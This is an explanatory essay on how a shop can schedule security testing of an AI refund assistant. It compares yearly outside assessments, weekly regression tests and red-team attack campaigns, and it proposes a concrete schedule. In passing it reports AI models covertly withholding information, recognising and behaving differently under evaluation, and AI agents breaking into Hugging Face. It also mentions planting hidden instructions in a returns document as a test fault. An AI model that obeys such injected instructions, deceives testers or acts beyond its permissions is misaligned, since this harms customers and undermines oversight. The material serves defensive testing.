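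Critics say this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The criticism seems fair given what Altman promised, though four narrow outside checks are more than the company's customers had before.

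This suggests how the shop could use outside assessors, though it doesn't show whether its assistant will keep to the refund policy. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation. A shop that tests its assistant every week could similarly ask its yearly assessors to check how well the weekly test works.

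Outside review also needs its own triggers. After reviewing part of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. It promised another if the final report contained further changes that affected its opinion. METR designed a separate exercise, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), to be repeated periodically regardless of releases. It covers a company's most capable internal models, which an assessment tied to public releases could miss.

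### What a yearly test does well

An independent assessor has less reason than the shop's own staff to overlook a fault that would delay a launch. Staff who wrote the system prompt also bring the same assumptions to testing it. If they never thought of a customer who claims to be a lawyer, their tests probably don't include one.

A long engagement gives people time to investigate oddities. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside teams using their own methods instead of rerunning the company's tests. In earlier cases, human reviewers of a coffee-ordering agent found 23 defects in conversations that an automatic check had passed. Expert testers also sensed a problem with the flattering GPT-4o update when the standard tests looked good. An assessor who can also read the payment code may find that the refund limit applies per request, so a customer can claim £90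 three times.

A yearly test can also reveal the combined effect of small changes. Suppose the shop edits its prompt every month, and each edit multiplies the rate of unauthorised refunds by 1.05. The first edit raises the rate from 0.5% to 0.525%, which no affordable test will detect. After twelve edits, the rate is 0.5% × 1.05¹², or about 0.9%. Comparing this year's assistant with last year's is far more likely to reveal the difference, provided that the assessors use the same attacks and effort for that part of the assessment. Otherwise, a stronger attacker can make the assistant seem weaker, as in Franco's comparison of two Claude models.

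According to the guidance on WithPCI's penetration-test requirement, a test that finds nothing usually points to shortcomings in the tester. That is too sweeping, since some systems are well defended, but the shop does need a way to tell whether a clean report is due to a secure assistant or a poor assessor.

Limited access and time can also restrict what outsiders find. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers had a total of six days on site to investigate. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

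### What continuous testing adds, and what it costs

The main argument for continuous testing is that it shortens the time a fault can go undetected. If a model changes at a random time, the next test comes, on average, half a testing interval later, which is six months for yearly tests and three and a half days for weekly ones.

Chauvin and colleagues observed 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If one change in ten seriously weakened security, a rate invented for this example, the shop would meet 0.086 serious changes a year. Yearly testing would leave it exposed for an average of 0.086 × 182.5, or about 16 days a year, and weekly testing for about seven hours. The average is a little misleading, because under yearly testing nothing would happen in most years, and about one year in twelve would bring a weakness that lasted for months. The calculation also assumes that either test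 would find the weakness.

Automatic tests are cheap enough to run on every version, so nobody has to decide whether a change looks important enough to test. They also leave a dated record. If a fraud appears in June, the shop can see which version last passed and rerun the attack against every later version that is still available.

False alarms are the best-known drawback of repeated assessment. A stale test set, which no longer matches current attacks, wastes less staff time but can do more harm. Suppose an AI assistant fails on 0.5% of attacks of the kinds in the test set and 10% of all others. In January, the set covers 90% of what attackers try, so the real failure rate is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.45%. By December, it covers only 40%, and the real rate has risen to 6.2%, while the regression test result has stayed at 0.5%.

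The shop can also fit its assistant to the test without meaning to. Suppose an employee tests 20 versions of the system prompt on 300 messages each and keeps the one with the fewest failures. If every version has a true failure rate of 2% and the results are independent, there is a 71% chance that at least one will show two failures or fewer, an apparent rate below 0.7%. That low rate is due to luck, and the chosen version will still fail 2% of the time with customers. To avoid this, the shop should choose a prompt using one set of messages and confirm its failure rate on another set that nobody has used.

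Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that special training cut covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts relevant information, from 13% to 0.4% in o3. OpenAI cautions that the models' growing ability to recognise evaluations may have confounded the result. A weekly test in which every customer is called Test User 1 is easy to recognise, so the shop should give its test orders realistic names, dates and spelling mistakes.

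Automated tests tend to find the faults their designers already know about. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic made a related criticism in November 2026, arguing that single prompts and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops. An automated attacker that adapts over several messages helps, but it still searches for the outcomes someone has specified.

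A yearly test can miss a fault that appears after the test is run. A weekly test can still miss that fault all year if nobody thought to check for it.

### A schedule for the refund assistant

The following schedule is an example with numbers chosen for this shop. It assumes that the shop rents its model and requires that fewer than 1% of dishonest requests end in an unauthorised refund, and that the payment service blocks any refund above £100 unless a person approves it. A program counts refunds from the payment records, and people check any suspected data leak.

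| Step | Trigger | Runs | Pass rule | Action on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change check | Every hour | 15 short requests to the endpoint, plus a comparison of the prompt, tools and policies with the approved copies | No alarm from the endpoint in two successive checks, and no unexplained difference in the files | Require human approval for every refund, restore any altered file, and start the regression test the same day |
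| Regression test | A confirmed alert, a new release, any edit to the assistant, or 30 days since the last test | 1,950 dishonest requests in different wordings and 500 honest ones | At most 12 unauthorised refunds and 16 wrongful refusals, and no leak of customer data | Roll back the shop's own edit. If the provider made the change, switch to a tested standby model or keep human approval |
| Fresh attacks | Every three months, before a move to a new or fully retrained model, and after the addition of a tool or document source | 300 new attack campaigns of up to 20 messages, 250 automated and 50 by people | At most 8 campaigns obtain an unauthorised refund, and none obtains customer data | Stay on or return to the approved version, repair the fault, add the successful attacks to the regression set, and test again with new ones |
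| Outside assessment | Every 12 months, and before the assistant gains a major new power | Three assessors for ten days, 300 attacks that only they keep, and five planted faults | The assessors find all five planted faults, and the shop fixes every serious finding and passes a retest | Remove the affected power until the retest. If the assessors miss a planted fault, extend the work or hire others |

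The hourly check requires two alarms in a row because it runs 8,760 times a year. With a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, single false alarms would interrupt the staff about nine times a year. If the checks were independent, two successive false alarms would occur less than once in a century. They won't be entirely independent, since a busy server could affect both, but the rule should still remove most false alarms while delaying real ones by an hour.

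This check can't detect a change in the software between the model and the customer, so the regression test has to go through the shop's live website. The 30-day limit exists for the same reason.

The limit of 12 unauthorised refunds in 1,950 independent runs supports the 1% ceiling. The 16 wrongful refusals support a separate claim that the assistant refuses fewer than 5% of honest requests. Without that second claim, the shop could pass the security test with an assistant that refused every request.

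An acceptable assistant will sometimes fail the test. If its true rate of unauthorised refunds is 0.5%, it would exceed the limit in nearly three of the year's 15 tests. At a true rate of 0.3%, it would pass about 99% of the time. The shop can therefore avoid most of these failures by keeping the true rate comfortably below the ceiling, for example by moving another check into the payment code.

After a failed test, the staff should look for the cause before rerunning it. If they retested immediately, an assistant with a 1% failure rate would have a nearly 10% chance of being approved, instead of 5%.

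The shop can easily roll back a system prompt because it has the old text, but it can't roll back a model if the provider has silently replaced the weights or withdrawn the old version. The schedule therefore includes a standby, either another model or a copy of an open model on a server that the shop controls. The standby needs the same monthly test and quarterly attacks. Otherwise, the shop could respond to an alarm by switching to a model whose own results are out of date.

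The quarterly attacks have a looser limit because a campaign gives the attacker up to 20 messages. Eight successes in 300 campaigns support a claim that fewer than 5% of campaigns by that mix of automated and human attackers work. A new version gets this test as well as the regression test because the most effective attack can change after full retraining. The recorded attacks are usually enough for an edit to the prompt.

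The planted faults help show whether a clean report means that the system has few faults or that the assessors missed them. Before the assessors arrive, someone at the shop puts five faults, such as a returns document with hidden instructions, into a copy of the system. Assessors who find only half of such faults would have a 3% chance of finding all five. The shop should also run its own regression test on the same copy. If that test misses three of the five faults, the assessors know where to begin improving it.

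Most of the cost is people's time. If a test conversation uses 20,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens, at assumed prices of $3 and $12 per million, a regression test of 2,450 conversations costs about $190. Fifteen such tests a year cost less than $3,000. The 50 human campaigns take about 100 hours a year at half an hour each, and the outside assessment takes 30 working days.

A smaller shop could cut that bill by giving the assistant less power. If the assistant can only suggest refunds for an employee to approve, and can't see other customers' data, a regression test after each known change and a short outside test once a year may well be enough. A shop that lets the assistant change delivery addresses or bank details should test more than this schedule requires, because one successful attack could cost far more than £100.
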